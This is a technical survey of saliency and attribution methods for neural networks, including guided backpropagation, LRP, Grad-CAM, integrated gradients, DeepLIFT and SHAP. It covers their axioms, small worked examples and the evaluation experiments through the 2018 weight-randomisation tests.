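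A second class score for the small network, $g = 5B - 3A$, shows what this removes. At $(2, 1)$ the score is $-3$ and its gradient is $(-3, 3)$. Guided backpropagation stops the negative signal at $A$, and $B$ is off, so the method returns $(0, 0)$, as if neither input mattered. In a large network some positive signals usually survive, so the map is rarely blank. But *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that neither guided backpropagation nor the deconvnet can identify a negative influence on the output.

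Springenberg and colleagues judged guided backpropagation by how its images looked. They compared it with the gradient and the deconvnet on the same units and reported a "striking difference in image quality". On a network trained with max-pooling, guided backpropagation again gave cleaner images than the deconvnet. They also stated in a figure caption that both guided backpropagation and the deconvnet compute an "imputed version" of the gradient rather than the true gradient. Later writers often grouped all three methods as gradient-based or heuristic saliency, although only the gradient is an exact derivative. An exact derivative describes the network's function even when it is uninformative, but a signal made by a custom rule needs a separate argument to connect it to that function.

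### Relevance propagation and gradient times input

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, wanted contributions instead of sensitivities. Their method, LRP for short, treats the output $f(x)$ as a quantity of "relevance" and passes it down layer by layer without changing the total:

$$f(x) = \cdots = \sum_{j} R_j^{(l+1)} = \sum_{i} R_i^{(l)} = \cdots = \sum_{i} R_i^{(1)}.$$

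This *conservation* rule is completeness with a baseline output of zero. In the basic version of the method, each unit $j$ divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what each added to its sum. If $a_i$ is the output of unit $i$ and $w_{ij}$ the weight from $i$ to $j$, then

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hj}}\,R_j.$$

A ReLU passes relevance through unchanged. An inactive unit receives no relevance because it contributed nothing to the layer above. In the small network at $(2, 1)$, the score of 3 comes entirely from $A$. The sum entering $A$ is 1, with 2 from $x_1$ and $-1$ from $x_2$, so $x_1$ gets $2 \times 3 = 6$ and $x_2$ gets $-1 \times 3 = -3$.

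Bach and colleagues warned that conservation alone neither fixes a unique answer nor guarantees a meaningful one. As a counterexample, they split the output of a linear model in proportion to the absolute size of each term. For $x_1 - x_2$ at $(3, 1)$ this gives 1.5 and 0.5, which add up to the correct total of 2 but credit $x_2$ with raising a score that it lowered. Additivity and dummy, from the cost-sharing literature, would have excluded this split. Bach and colleagues instead left the definition as a set of constraints that many rules can meet. The basic rule can give very large values when a unit's inputs nearly cancel, so one variant adds a small constant $\epsilon$ to the denominator, and conservation then holds only approximately. Another distributes positive and negative contributions separately, with weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that add up to 1. When $A$ has a relevance of 6 to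 divide at the input $(3, 1)$, the basic rule gives 9 and $-3$, while the second variant with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = -1$ gives 12 and $-6$.

A year later, *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) showed that the basic rule of LRP, which its inventors described as working without gradients, equals *gradient times input* under certain conditions. The paper wrote the rule out for two successive layers. The output of each middle unit appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so it cancels. This leaves the input multiplied by the product of the weights along the active connections, and that product is the gradient. The proof assumes ReLUs or other piecewise linear units, $\epsilon = 0$, and denominators that include each unit's constant term.

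| Method | Signal that leaves a ReLU | Scores for $f$ at $(2,1)$ | Scores for $g$ at $(2,1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | $R$ if $z > 0$, otherwise 0 | $(3, -3)$ | $(-3, 3)$ |
| Deconvnet | $R$ if $R > 0$, otherwise 0 | $(-2, 2)$ | $(-5, 5)$ |
| Guided backpropagation | $R$ if $z > 0$ and $R > 0$, otherwise 0 | $(3, -3)$ | $(0, 0)$ |
| LRP, basic rule | $R$, which is 0 for an inactive unit | $(6, -3)$ | $(-6, 3)$ |
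| Gradient times input | As for the plain gradient | $(6, -3)$ | $(-6, 3)$ |

Shrikumar and colleagues preferred gradient times input to the gradient alone because it estimates how much the output would change if a feature were set to zero. They also thought it made better pictures. Like basic LRP, it gives features no credit where the output is flat, a weakness described in the first section.

To show that this matters in practice, Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network on artificial DNA sequences. Positive sequences contained both GATA and CAGATG, and negative sequences contained just one of them, so a network had to use both patterns to do well. On a correctly classified sequence, gradient times input missed GATA. DeepLIFT, the method the paper introduced, compares each unit's output with its output on a reference input, and it found both patterns. One plotted sequence is weak evidence,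 but the researchers had at least built the data and knew what the network needed to find.

### Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM

Guided backpropagation could produce maps that looked much the same for different classes, which was a problem for explaining a particular class. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) showed this with a photograph of a cat and a dog, where the maps of the evidence for "tiger cat" and "boxer" looked very similar. They described such maps as "nearly identical".

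Their own method stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer, where feature maps respond to things like object parts but still record where they are. Let $y$ be the class score and $A^k$ the $k$-th feature map, with $Z$ positions. Then

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big).$$

The first formula gives each feature map a weight, its average derivative. The second adds up the weighted feature maps, then applies a ReLU to the sum to remove the regions that count against the class. The backward pass uses exact derivatives, with no altered rule at the network's own ReLUs. An earlier method, CAM, produced similar maps, but only for networks with a particular kind of final layer. Giving a standard network that layer raised its classification error by about 3 percentage points.

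Grad-CAM's maps are coarse, 14 by 14 cells for the networks in the paper. To add detail, Selvaraju and colleagues enlarged the map and multiplied it, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation map, calling the result *Guided Grad-CAM*. In the cat photograph it highlighted the animal's stripes, which they took as a sign that stripes are important for recognising a tiger cat. But the stripes came from guided backpropagation, since Grad-CAM is too coarse to show them, and according to the paper, guided backpropagation would have produced much the same map for "boxer".

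### Sharpness, boxes and crowd workers

People mostly judged these methods by looking at the maps. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) introduced software that put the methods side by side. Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues compared maps of two photographs and concluded that the images "very clearly show the progress" in the field, with guided backpropagation giving the sharpest maps. They then used guided backpropagation to compare four networks, and observed that the more accurate ones seemed to rely on more sharply focused features.

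Researchers also scored maps by their overlap with human-drawn boxes. On the standard test, Grad-CAM had a first-choice error of 56.5%, against 61.1% for the plain gradient. Samek and colleagues had already explained why overlap is the wrong target. A handwritten 3 differs from an 8 partly because it lacks strokes on the left, so a map that covers only the digit does not explain the decision. High overlap is also easy to achieve. In 2016, Mahendran and Vedaldi's *Salient deconvolutional networks* used several methods to outline objects with the help of a segmentation program, and scored the area shared by the predicted and true outlines as a percentage of the area covered by either. The plain gradient scored 57.1, the deconvnet 48.3, and a fixed blob used for every photograph 46.3.

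Selvaraju and colleagues also showed crowd workers maps made from photographs with two kinds of object, and asked them to name the kind that each map explained. The workers were right 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44% with guided backpropagation, while guessing would give about 50%. In another study, workers saw maps from two networks that had made the same correct prediction, and rated which network was more reliable on a scale from $-2$ to 2. They favoured the more accurate network by 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and by 1.00 with guided backpropagation. The 1.00 for guided backpropagation should have been worrying, because workers formed a fairly confident and correct opinion of a network from maps that didn't let them identify the class being explained.

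One of the paper's case studies is more persuasive than either survey. A network trained to distinguish doctors from nurses did poorly on new images, and Grad-CAM showed that the network relied on faces and hairstyles. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers balanced the training images by gender, accuracy rose from 82% to 90%.

### The occlusion test

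Samek and colleagues believed that they were the first to ask how to evaluate such maps objectively. Their answer extended a procedure that Bach and colleagues had used on black-and-white images. If a map is right about which regions matter, destroying those regions should lower the class score quickly. The test works as follows:

1. Compute the map for the class that the network predicts, divide the image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels, and rank the squares by their scores.
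2. Replace the pixels of the top-ranked square with random values and record the new class score.
3. Do the same to the next square, keeping the earlier damage, until 100 squares (15.7% of the image) are gone.
4. Average the drop in score over all steps and images.

With $x^{(k)}$ for the image after $k$ replacements and $L$ for the number of steps, the result is

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\Big\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)})\Big\rangle,$$

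where the angle brackets stand for the average over images. AOPC is short for the area over the perturbation curve, and a larger value means a better map. Samek and colleagues used 5,040 images from each of three collections, repeated the random replacement ten times, and compared every method with a random ranking of the squares.

LRP performed best on all three collections, followed by the deconvnet and then the plain gradient. On one collection, the gradient did worse than the random ranking. Samek and colleagues attributed this to differences between that collection's images and the network's training images, which made the network's gradients unreliable.

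This may not be a reliable ranking of faithfulness. All five researchers had helped to invent LRP, although they used published networks and did not tune LRP's settings. More importantly, the test measures contribution, while the gradient measures sensitivity. Since basic LRP is close to gradient times input, some of its lead may have come from multiplying by the pixel values and keeping the signs. The random squares also produce images unlike any in the training data. Grün and colleagues found that even the colour of the covering square changed which regions appeared important.

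Samek and colleagues added a second measure, the file size of the map, reasoning that a good map is sparse and not noisy. LRP again scored best, with the deconvnet second. This measure quantifies a preference for clean pictures, so a blank map would get the best score.

In a different use of occlusion, Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of 2,510 images, recorded the change in score for each patch, and correlated the results with each method's map. The rank correlations were 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM, 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. All three are low, and the first two are nearly equal. Neither occlusion experiment indicated what the randomisation tests of 2018 would find. Guided Grad-CAM failed those tests, while Grad-CAM passed, as did the plain gradient, which had come last in the test of Samek and colleagues.

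### Maps that barely changed with the neuron

Mahendran and Vedaldi came closest to exposing the problem with an experiment that swapped the neuron being explained. They observed that every backward pass depends on the choice of neuron and on a record from the forward pass of which ReLUs were on and where the largest values were in each pooling layer. If the map explains the neuron, choosing a different neuron should change the map.

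Mahendran and Vedaldi ran a photograph of a house through a standard network and kept the record of the forward pass fixed. For the plain gradient, the deconvnet and a close relative of guided backpropagation that they called DeSaliNet, they then ran the backward pass from three starting points: the most active neuron, another neuron picked at random, and a random positive mixture of all the neurons in the layer. Changing the starting point barely changed the pictures, especially for the top layer, where each neuron stands for a class. They concluded that the forward record dominates the result and that such maps reveal little about individual neurons.

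To find the source of the sharpness, they also built eight versions of the backward pass by switching three design choices on and off. Only the versions with the backward ReLU recovered the edges of objects. Even a random positive starting signal gave a picture with clear edges. The sharpness that made people prefer guided backpropagation therefore came largely from its altered rule, and was not a sign that the map had captured the reasons for a prediction.

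The swap did not separate good methods from bad, since the plain gradient looked as unselective as the others. An exact derivative can look unselective and still be correct. If two class scores depend on the same pixels, their gradient maps should look alike, and dropping the signs makes them look even more alike. In the small network, $f$ and $g$ have opposite gradients at $(2, 1)$, but the absolute values of both are $(3, 3)$. The same explanation isn't available for an imputed signal, because nothing ties it to the score. Mahendran and Vedaldi noted that only the plain gradient had an immediate interpretation, but they judged similarity by eye and did not pursue the difference. They also tried random filter weights, two years before the randomisation tests, but only to show that a network's architecture determines how large an area a neuron's map can cover.

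Few people seem to have stopped using the methods because of the result. Selvaraju and colleagues saw the same symptom that year and treated it as imprecise localization, which multiplying by a second map could fix. Eight years later, Wang and colleagues described the deconvnet in their review and referred readers to Mahendran and Vedaldi for a general framework covering it and the plain gradient, but that passage did not mention the swap.

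## Integrated gradients and its axioms, 2016 to 2017

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because no experiment they could think of could separate errors caused by the altered data, the model and the attribution method. In an occlusion test, a large drop in the class score may mean that the method found the right pixels, or only that the network was not trained on photographs with parts missing. Comparing attributions with human-drawn boxes is also unreliable, because a box around a butterfly on a leaf excludes the background, which the network may be using.

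Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, all at Google, had first tried such tests in *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016), an earlier version of the work. They compared integrated gradients with the plain gradient on 150 photographs by blacking out the 5,000 highest-scored pixels, a tenth of each image. The class score fell more when integrated gradients had chosen the pixels. On 100 photographs with human-drawn boxes around the objects, integrated gradients put a larger share of the attribution inside the box than the plain gradient did in 82 cases. They attached caveats to both results for the reasons above. They also wrote that they had spent a lot of time "eyeballing" maps, and admitted that this was subjective and open to cherry-picking. Their 2017 paper left out both experiments but kept the objections to such tests.

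Their objection is sound for tests that alter the image or compare the map with a person's idea of the right answer. But it covers fewer experiments than they thought, because a test can change the network and leave the image alone, as Adebayo and colleagues did a year later.

### Six axioms

Let $F$ be the network's score for one class, $x$ the input and $x'$ the baseline. The 2017 paper uses these axioms:

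- *Sensitivity(a)*: if $x$ and $x'$ differ in only one feature and $F(x) \neq F(x')$, that feature gets a nonzero score.
- *Implementation invariance*: if two networks give the same output for every input, they get the same attributions, however they are built.
- *Completeness*: the scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$.
- *Dummy*, which the paper calls Sensitivity(b): if $F$ does not depend on a feature, that feature gets zero.
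- *Linearity*: the attributions for $aF + bG$ are $a$ times those for $F$ plus $b$ times those for $G$.
- *Symmetry preservation*: if swapping two features never changes $F$, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal scores.

Most of this came from cost sharing. Sun and Sundararajan had already stated completeness, dummy, additivity and a symmetry condition for changes between any two points, and had given the Aumann-Shapley formula for that setting. The 2017 paper applied the formula to networks, dropping the earlier restriction to functions not learned from data. It also added the first two axioms on the list and used them mainly to judge existing methods.

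Sensitivity(a) is a weak requirement, since any method that satisfies completeness and gives zero to unchanged features also satisfies it. This weakness makes it useful for criticizing methods, because it applies even to those whose inventors never meant the scores to add up to a particular total.

Implementation invariance is taken for granted in cost sharing, but it restricts how networks can be explained. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that a network often has more weights than its function requires, so training from different starting points can produce different weights that compute the same function. They considered it undesirable for attributions to differ for this reason. This is reasonable if the purpose is to explain the function. But someone who wants to know which intermediate steps a network takes might want different explanations for two networks that compute the same function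 in different ways, which the axiom does not allow.

### Adding up gradients along a line

The 2016 paper illustrates the problem with plain gradients using a photograph of a reflex camera, which the Inception network labelled correctly with a score of 0.9938. Most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of or above the camera. When the researchers blacked out those areas, the score rose slightly, to 0.9966, so the prediction had not depended on them.

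Sundararajan and colleagues took thirty random photographs and scaled the brightness of each from black up to its normal level. The score always rose and then levelled off, for most photographs at about a fifth of full brightness. The gradient at full brightness is therefore small, and the large gradients occur in the dim images, where the score is still rising.

Integrated gradients collects the gradients from the whole climb. Divide the straight line from $x'$ to $x$ into $m$ equal steps. In each step feature $i$ changes by $(x_i - x'_i)/m$, and if the steps are small, the score changes by roughly the sum over all features of this amount times the derivative. Credit each feature with its own term in the sum, and add up its credit over all the steps:

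$$(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\Big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\Big).$$

As the steps shrink, this becomes

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha,$$

which is the Aumann-Shapley formula with the baseline in place of zero demand.

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let $g(\alpha) = F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ be the score at the point a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the line, so that $g(0) = F(x')$ and $g(1) = F(x)$. By the chain rule,

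$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big).$$

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives $F(x) - F(x')$ on the left and the sum of the $\mathrm{IG}_i$ on the right.

Integrated gradients also satisfies the other axioms. It gives the same attributions for any two networks that compute $F$, because its formula depends on the network only through the derivatives of $F$. If $F$ ignores a feature, the derivative with respect to that feature is zero everywhere, so the feature gets zero attribution. The method is linear in $F$ because derivatives and integrals are linear. It also preserves symmetry. If two interchangeable features have equal values at the baseline and equal values at the input, they are equal all along the line between the two points, so their derivatives and attributions are equal too.

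The proof of completeness needs the derivatives to exist at almost every point of the line. A ReLU has no derivative where its input is zero, but a line usually crosses such places at isolated points, which don't affect an integral. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) give an exception in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*. For $\max(x_1, x_2)$, the whole line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ lies on the kink at $x_1 = x_2$, so integrated gradients is undefined.

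In the first section, the gradient of $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$ was 0. Along the line from 0 to 2, the derivative is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. Its average is 1/2, so integrated gradients gives $2 \times 1/2 = 1$.

A computer has to approximate the integral with a finite number of steps. With five, it evaluates the derivative at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The derivative is 1 at the first two points and 0 at the rest, so the result is $2 \times 2/5 = 0.8$. With 21 steps the result is about 0.95. With one step the computer uses only the endpoint and the result is 0, the same as gradient times input. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient calls usually brought the sum within 5% of the correct total, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. Completeness gives the user a way to check the approximation. If the scores don't add up to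 the difference in output, the user should take more steps.

Integrated gradients helped reveal a design flaw in a network that predicted whether a molecule would be active against a biological target. Sundararajan and colleagues noticed that several carbon atoms in one molecule had exactly the same attribution, 0.0043, although they were bonded to different atoms. The network had only one convolutional layer, so it didn't combine the information about atoms and bonds well enough to tell these carbons apart. This is better evidence than a map that looks right, because the researchers could confirm the finding from the network's architecture. But it doesn't favour integrated gradients over the plain gradient, since a network that treats two atoms identically also has equal derivatives for them.

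Integrated gradients can produce artefacts even though it satisfies all six axioms. With a black baseline, the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is zero for every black pixel, so a black pixel gets zero attribution even if the network's output depends on it being black. The 2017 paper's conclusion that the axiomatic approach rules out artefacts of the attribution method is therefore too strong.

### The methods the axioms ruled out

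Sundararajan and colleagues rejected the plain gradient, the deconvnet and guided backpropagation for breaking Sensitivity(a), and DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) for breaking implementation invariance. Apart from the flat function above, their counterexamples all come from one pair of small networks:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big), \qquad g = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big).$$

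The two networks compute the same function. If $x_1 \geq 1$, both inner expressions equal $x_1 - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$. If $x_1 < 1$, neither inner expression is positive, so both outputs are 0. Both output 1 at the input $(3, 1)$ and 0 at the baseline $(0, 0)$.

| Method | Scores for $f$ at $(3,1)$ | Scores for $g$ at $(3,1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | $(1.5, -0.5)$ | $(1.5, -0.5)$ |
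| Plain gradient | $(1, -1)$ | $(1, -1)$ |
| Deconvnet and guided backpropagation | $(1, 0)$ | $(1, 0)$ |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | $(1.5, -0.5)$ | $(2, -1)$ |
| LRP, basic rule | $(1.5, -0.5)$ | $(2, -1)$ |

The violation of Sensitivity(a) appears when the baseline is $(3, 0)$ instead. The output there is 2, and raising $x_2$ from 0 to 1 lowers it by 1. Only $x_2$ has changed, yet guided backpropagation and the deconvnet give it zero attribution because both methods discard the negative signal that arrives at $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$.

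The plain gradient correctly gives $x_2$ a score of $-1$ here. It breaks Sensitivity(a) only where the function is flat at the input, because a derivative describes a single point. Guided backpropagation and the deconvnet also break it where the function is not flat, because they discard part of the derivative. The main text of the 2017 paper obscures this difference by saying that these two methods fail because they send signals only through ReLUs that are active at the input, "similar to gradients". That is not true of the deconvnet, which ignores whether a ReLU is active. Saying only that a method breaks Sensitivity(a) does not distinguish the exact derivative from the two altered ones.

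Implementation invariance does separate them. In 2016 Sundararajan and colleagues said that guided backpropagation and the deconvnet violate that axiom too, a claim they didn't repeat in 2017. A one-variable example shows that guided backpropagation violates it. The expressions $-x$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ define the same function, whose gradient at $x = 1$ is $-1$. Guided backpropagation returns $-1$ for the first expression but 0 for the second, because the only active ReLU receives a negative signal.

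So the plain gradient satisfies one of the axioms and guided backpropagation violates it, just as the gradient passed the 2018 randomisation tests and guided backpropagation failed them. But DeepLIFT and LRP also violate the axiom, and an axiom doesn't measure how serious a violation is. These small examples don't suggest that guided backpropagation would produce nearly the same picture for a network with random weights as for a trained one.

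### DeepLIFT and finite differences

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) gave the fullest account of DeepLIFT in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. The user chooses a reference input, which serves as the baseline, and the method records every unit's output on it. For the input being explained, the method then divides the change in each unit's output from its reference value, $\Delta t$, among that unit's inputs. If $C_i$ is the part credited to input $i$, the parts must satisfy $\sum_i C_i = \Delta t$, which is completeness applied to every unit.

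DeepLIFT divides each input's contribution by the change in that input to get a *multiplier*, $m_i = C_i/\Delta x_i$, which it uses as backpropagation uses a derivative. It multiplies the multipliers along each path through the network and sums over paths, so it needs only one backward pass. Under the *Rescale* rule, the multiplier of a ReLU is the change in its output divided by the change in its input. When $x$ goes from 0 to 2 in $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, the ReLU's input falls from 1 to $-1$ and its output from 1 to 0. The ReLU's multiplier is therefore 1/2, and $x$ gets a contribution of 1, which is the full change in the function's output. The multiplier is the average slope over the whole change, so it is nonzero even though the derivative at $x = 2$ is 0.

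Slopes of this second kind depend on how a network breaks its function into steps. In $f$, the input of the final ReLU rises from $-1$ to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 1/2. This turns the contributions of 3 from $x_1$ and $-1$ from $x_2$ into 1.5 and $-0.5$. The network $g$ gives the same output as $f$ for every input, but it adds the constant $-1$ inside the first ReLU instead of the final one. The first ReLU's input then rises from $-1$ to 2 and its output from 0 to 2, so its multiplier is 2/3. The final ReLU's input rises from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 1. As a result, $x_1$ gets $3 \times 2/3 = 2$ and $x_2$ gets $-1$, instead of 1.5 and $-0.5$.

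Derivatives don't have this problem, because the chain rule gives the same result however a function is broken up. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that the chain rule fails for finite differences, using an inequality in which a single quantity $h$ lies between the input and the output. The inequality is wrong. The slope from the input to $h$, times the slope from $h$ to the output, always equals the slope from the input to the output, because the change in $h$ cancels. The rule fails only where a unit combines several inputs, as in the pair of networks above. Sundararajan and colleagues' conclusion about DeepLIFT is still correct. Sarpong and Commey list DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule as implementation invariant, but the pair of networks shows that it isn't.

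The LRP results in the table come from the basic rule, which ignores each unit's constant term. If the denominators include the constants, LRP equals gradient times input and gives $(3, -1)$ for both networks. This version satisfies implementation invariance but violates Sensitivity(a) in flat regions, so each version of LRP violates one of the two axioms.

Some of the experiments that Shrikumar and colleagues ran to test DeepLIFT bear on whether experiments could have exposed the flaws in guided backpropagation. In one, they trained a network on artificial DNA sequences into which they had inserted two short patterns, TAL1 and GATA1. The network had separate outputs for detecting each pattern and for detecting both. Guided backpropagation, multiplied by the input, gave TAL1 positive credit for the output that was supposed to detect only GATA1. The network might really have used TAL1 for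 that output, and this kind of doubt led Sundararajan and colleagues to axioms. But Shrikumar and colleagues applied all the methods to the same network and reported this error only for guided backpropagation, so the error more likely came from the method than from the network.

Shrikumar and colleagues also compared methods on handwritten digits, by erasing up to 157 pixels (20% of the image) to turn one digit into another. Guided backpropagation was again poor at telling classes apart. Integrated gradients did about as well as gradient times input, which they took as a sign that flat regions are uncommon in digit classifiers. The weakness that makes the gradient fail the axioms therefore made little difference in this experiment. Their paper also warned that Guided Grad-CAM inherits the limitations of guided backpropagation, because it multiplies the Grad-CAM map by a signal that lacks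 its negative part. They drew this conclusion from the method's rule alone, over a year before the randomisation tests.

### The case for the straight line

Many paths lead from the baseline to the input, and each gives a different attribution. Sundararajan and colleagues argued for the straight path in two steps. They first stated that path methods are the only methods that satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. They relied on Friedman's theorem for the proof, arguing that a cost-sharing problem is an attribution problem with the baseline fixed at zero.

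Second, they argued that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry. Take $F = x_1x_2$ and move from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$ along the curve $(t, t^2)$, so that $x_1$ runs ahead of $x_2$. The first feature gets

$$\int_0^1 t^2\,dt = \tfrac{1}{3}, \qquad \text{and the second gets} \qquad \int_0^1 t \cdot 2t\,dt = \tfrac{2}{3},$$

although the two play identical roles. The general proof builds a function like this for any path that leaves the straight line. Wherever one feature runs ahead of another, the function behaves like a product of the two, and elsewhere on the path it is constant. The function is symmetric, but the feature that lags behind gets more credit.

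Later papers found counterexamples to both steps of the argument. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) gives one to the first step. The original 2017 paper had already acknowledged that the argument singles out integrated gradients only among methods that use a single path. The Shapley-Shubik method, which averages over several paths, satisfies all the same axioms.

### SHAP and the discrete Shapley value

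Other researchers were bringing that second method into machine learning at the same time. In the month when the first paper on integrated gradients appeared, Lundberg and Lee (2016), in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, announced that a single additive representation could unify existing explanation methods. They developed the idea in the paper that introduced SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations. There Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the participants in a game. The worth of a subset $S$ is the output the model is expected to give when only the features in $S$ are known,

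$$v(S) = E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S],$$

and a feature's score is its Shapley value in this game.

Lundberg and Lee supported the choice with three properties. *Local accuracy* is completeness with the average output as the starting point. *Missingness* requires a score of zero for features absent from the input. *Consistency*, which is Young's monotonicity condition from cost sharing, requires that a feature's score not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much to every subset as before. They proved that, for a given way of treating absent features, only the Shapley value has all three properties. Their theorem covers any explanation that assigns one number to each feature and adds up the numbers of those present. They placed DeepLIFT, LRP and LIME in this class; LIME fits a small linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input. Methods in the class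 that don't produce Shapley values therefore violate local accuracy or consistency.

The theorem doesn't determine how to treat absent features, and most models can't run with inputs missing. Lundberg and Lee estimated the expected output by assuming the features are independent or, more simply, by replacing absent features with their averages. With these averages as the baseline, SHAP becomes the Shapley-Shubik method.

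Sundararajan and colleagues compared integrated gradients with the Shapley-Shubik method on $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 3)$. Along the straight line from baseline to input, $x_1$ is smaller than $x_2$, so the output depends only on $x_1$ and integrated gradients gives $(1, 0)$. The Shapley-Shubik method changes one feature at a time and averages over both orders. In each order, the first change leaves the minimum at 0 and the second raises it to 1, so each feature gets 1/2.

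If the features are bicycle frames and pairs of wheels, one frame and three pairs make one bicycle. Integrated gradients credits the frame with the whole bicycle because frames are the bottleneck all along the path from the baseline. The Shapley value splits the credit because neither part makes a bicycle without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues thought it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer, but Shrikumar and colleagues called it misleading to give one input all the credit. They added a second rule to DeepLIFT, *RevealCancel*, which splits the credit equally in this case. Integrated gradients also behaves oddly near a tie, where a tiny change in one feature can transfer all the credit to the other. It gives $(1, 0)$ at the input $(1, 1.01)$ and $(0, 1.01)$ at $(1.02, 1.01)$.

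Lundberg and Lee asked people about a similar case. Three men share a profit set by their best individual score in a quiz. They score 5, 4 and 0, so the profit is 5 dollars. Shapley values divide it into 3, 2 and 0, whereas integrated gradients from a baseline of zero would give 5, 0 and 0. The answers of 52 participants agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or the original DeepLIFT (integrated gradients was not in the comparison). Since the participants fully understood the rule, this is a fair test of what people regard as a just division, but it is not evidence that Shapley values describe a neural network more faithfully.

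Cost was the practical argument for integrated gradients. Exact Shapley values require the model's output for every subset of features, and Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm*, put the limit at 20 to 25 features. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000, and following even one order of arrival takes 10,000 calls to the network. Lundberg and Lee reduced the cost with a method called Kernel SHAP, which evaluates a sample of subsets and fits a linear regression to the outputs. They proved that the regression gives exact Shapley values if it includes every subset and weights a subset of $s$ out of $M$ features by

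$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)}.$$

Sundararajan and colleagues also suspected that Shapley-Shubik would produce artefacts, because it feeds the network mixtures of input and baseline that may not resemble anything in the training data. The same concern applies to their own method, integrated gradients. Dimming a photograph still gives a plausible photograph, but scaling all of a molecule's features to 40% does not give a molecule. For such cases, they had only speculated in 2016 that scaling up the input switches on the ReLUs one after another and so explores most of what contributes to the prediction.

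Ancona and colleagues proved that, for a linear model with a zero baseline, these methods all give the exact Shapley values, so the choice between them makes no difference. For other models, they questioned whether the Aumann-Shapley method, which is based on the idea of very many participants with negligible individual effects, suits a network with a limited number of inputs, any of which may matter a great deal.

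## Tests with randomised weights and labels, 2018

In early 2018, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues at Google Brain ran a kind of experiment that Sundararajan and colleagues, in another group at Google, had overlooked. They replaced trained weights with random numbers and checked whether the saliency maps changed, and presented the work at a workshop as *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). Two of the inventors of integrated gradients (IG) objected in June, and in October a larger study reached a different conclusion about IG.

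### The workshop paper

Adebayo and colleagues used three image classifiers. Inception v3, a large convolutional network, was trained on ImageNet photographs. The other two were small networks, one convolutional and one not, trained on MNIST's handwritten digits.

They randomised the weights in two ways. *Cascading randomisation* starts at the output layer and moves step by step towards the input until no trained weights remain. *Layer-by-layer randomisation* randomises a single layer and leaves the others as trained, to find out which layers a map depends on. After each step they recomputed the map for the same image and compared it with the original by rank correlation, which is 1 if both maps rank the pixels by score in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. They averaged this correlation over 200 examples for each collection of images.

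The maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not change, however much of the network the researchers randomised. For the plain gradient and IG, the correlation fell at first and then held steady through most of the remaining steps. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that networks with random weights produce explanations similar to those of trained networks, and the title of their paper applies this conclusion to local explanation methods in general.

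They suspected that the maps mostly reflect the lower layers, where a convolutional architecture picks up simple visual patterns even without training. As evidence, they cited a simple classifier that misread only 2% of MNIST digits when trained on the features of a network with random weights. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, reports 4% accuracy for the same method on ImageNet, where guessing among 1,000 classes would give 0.1%. A map of a random network may therefore legitimately show something of the image. The textbook requires only that the map change noticeably when the network does.

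### The reply about integrated gradients

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note About*, replied only about IG on MNIST. They attributed the high correlations to Adebayo and colleagues' decisions to take absolute values of the scores and to count pixels that score zero regardless of the network.

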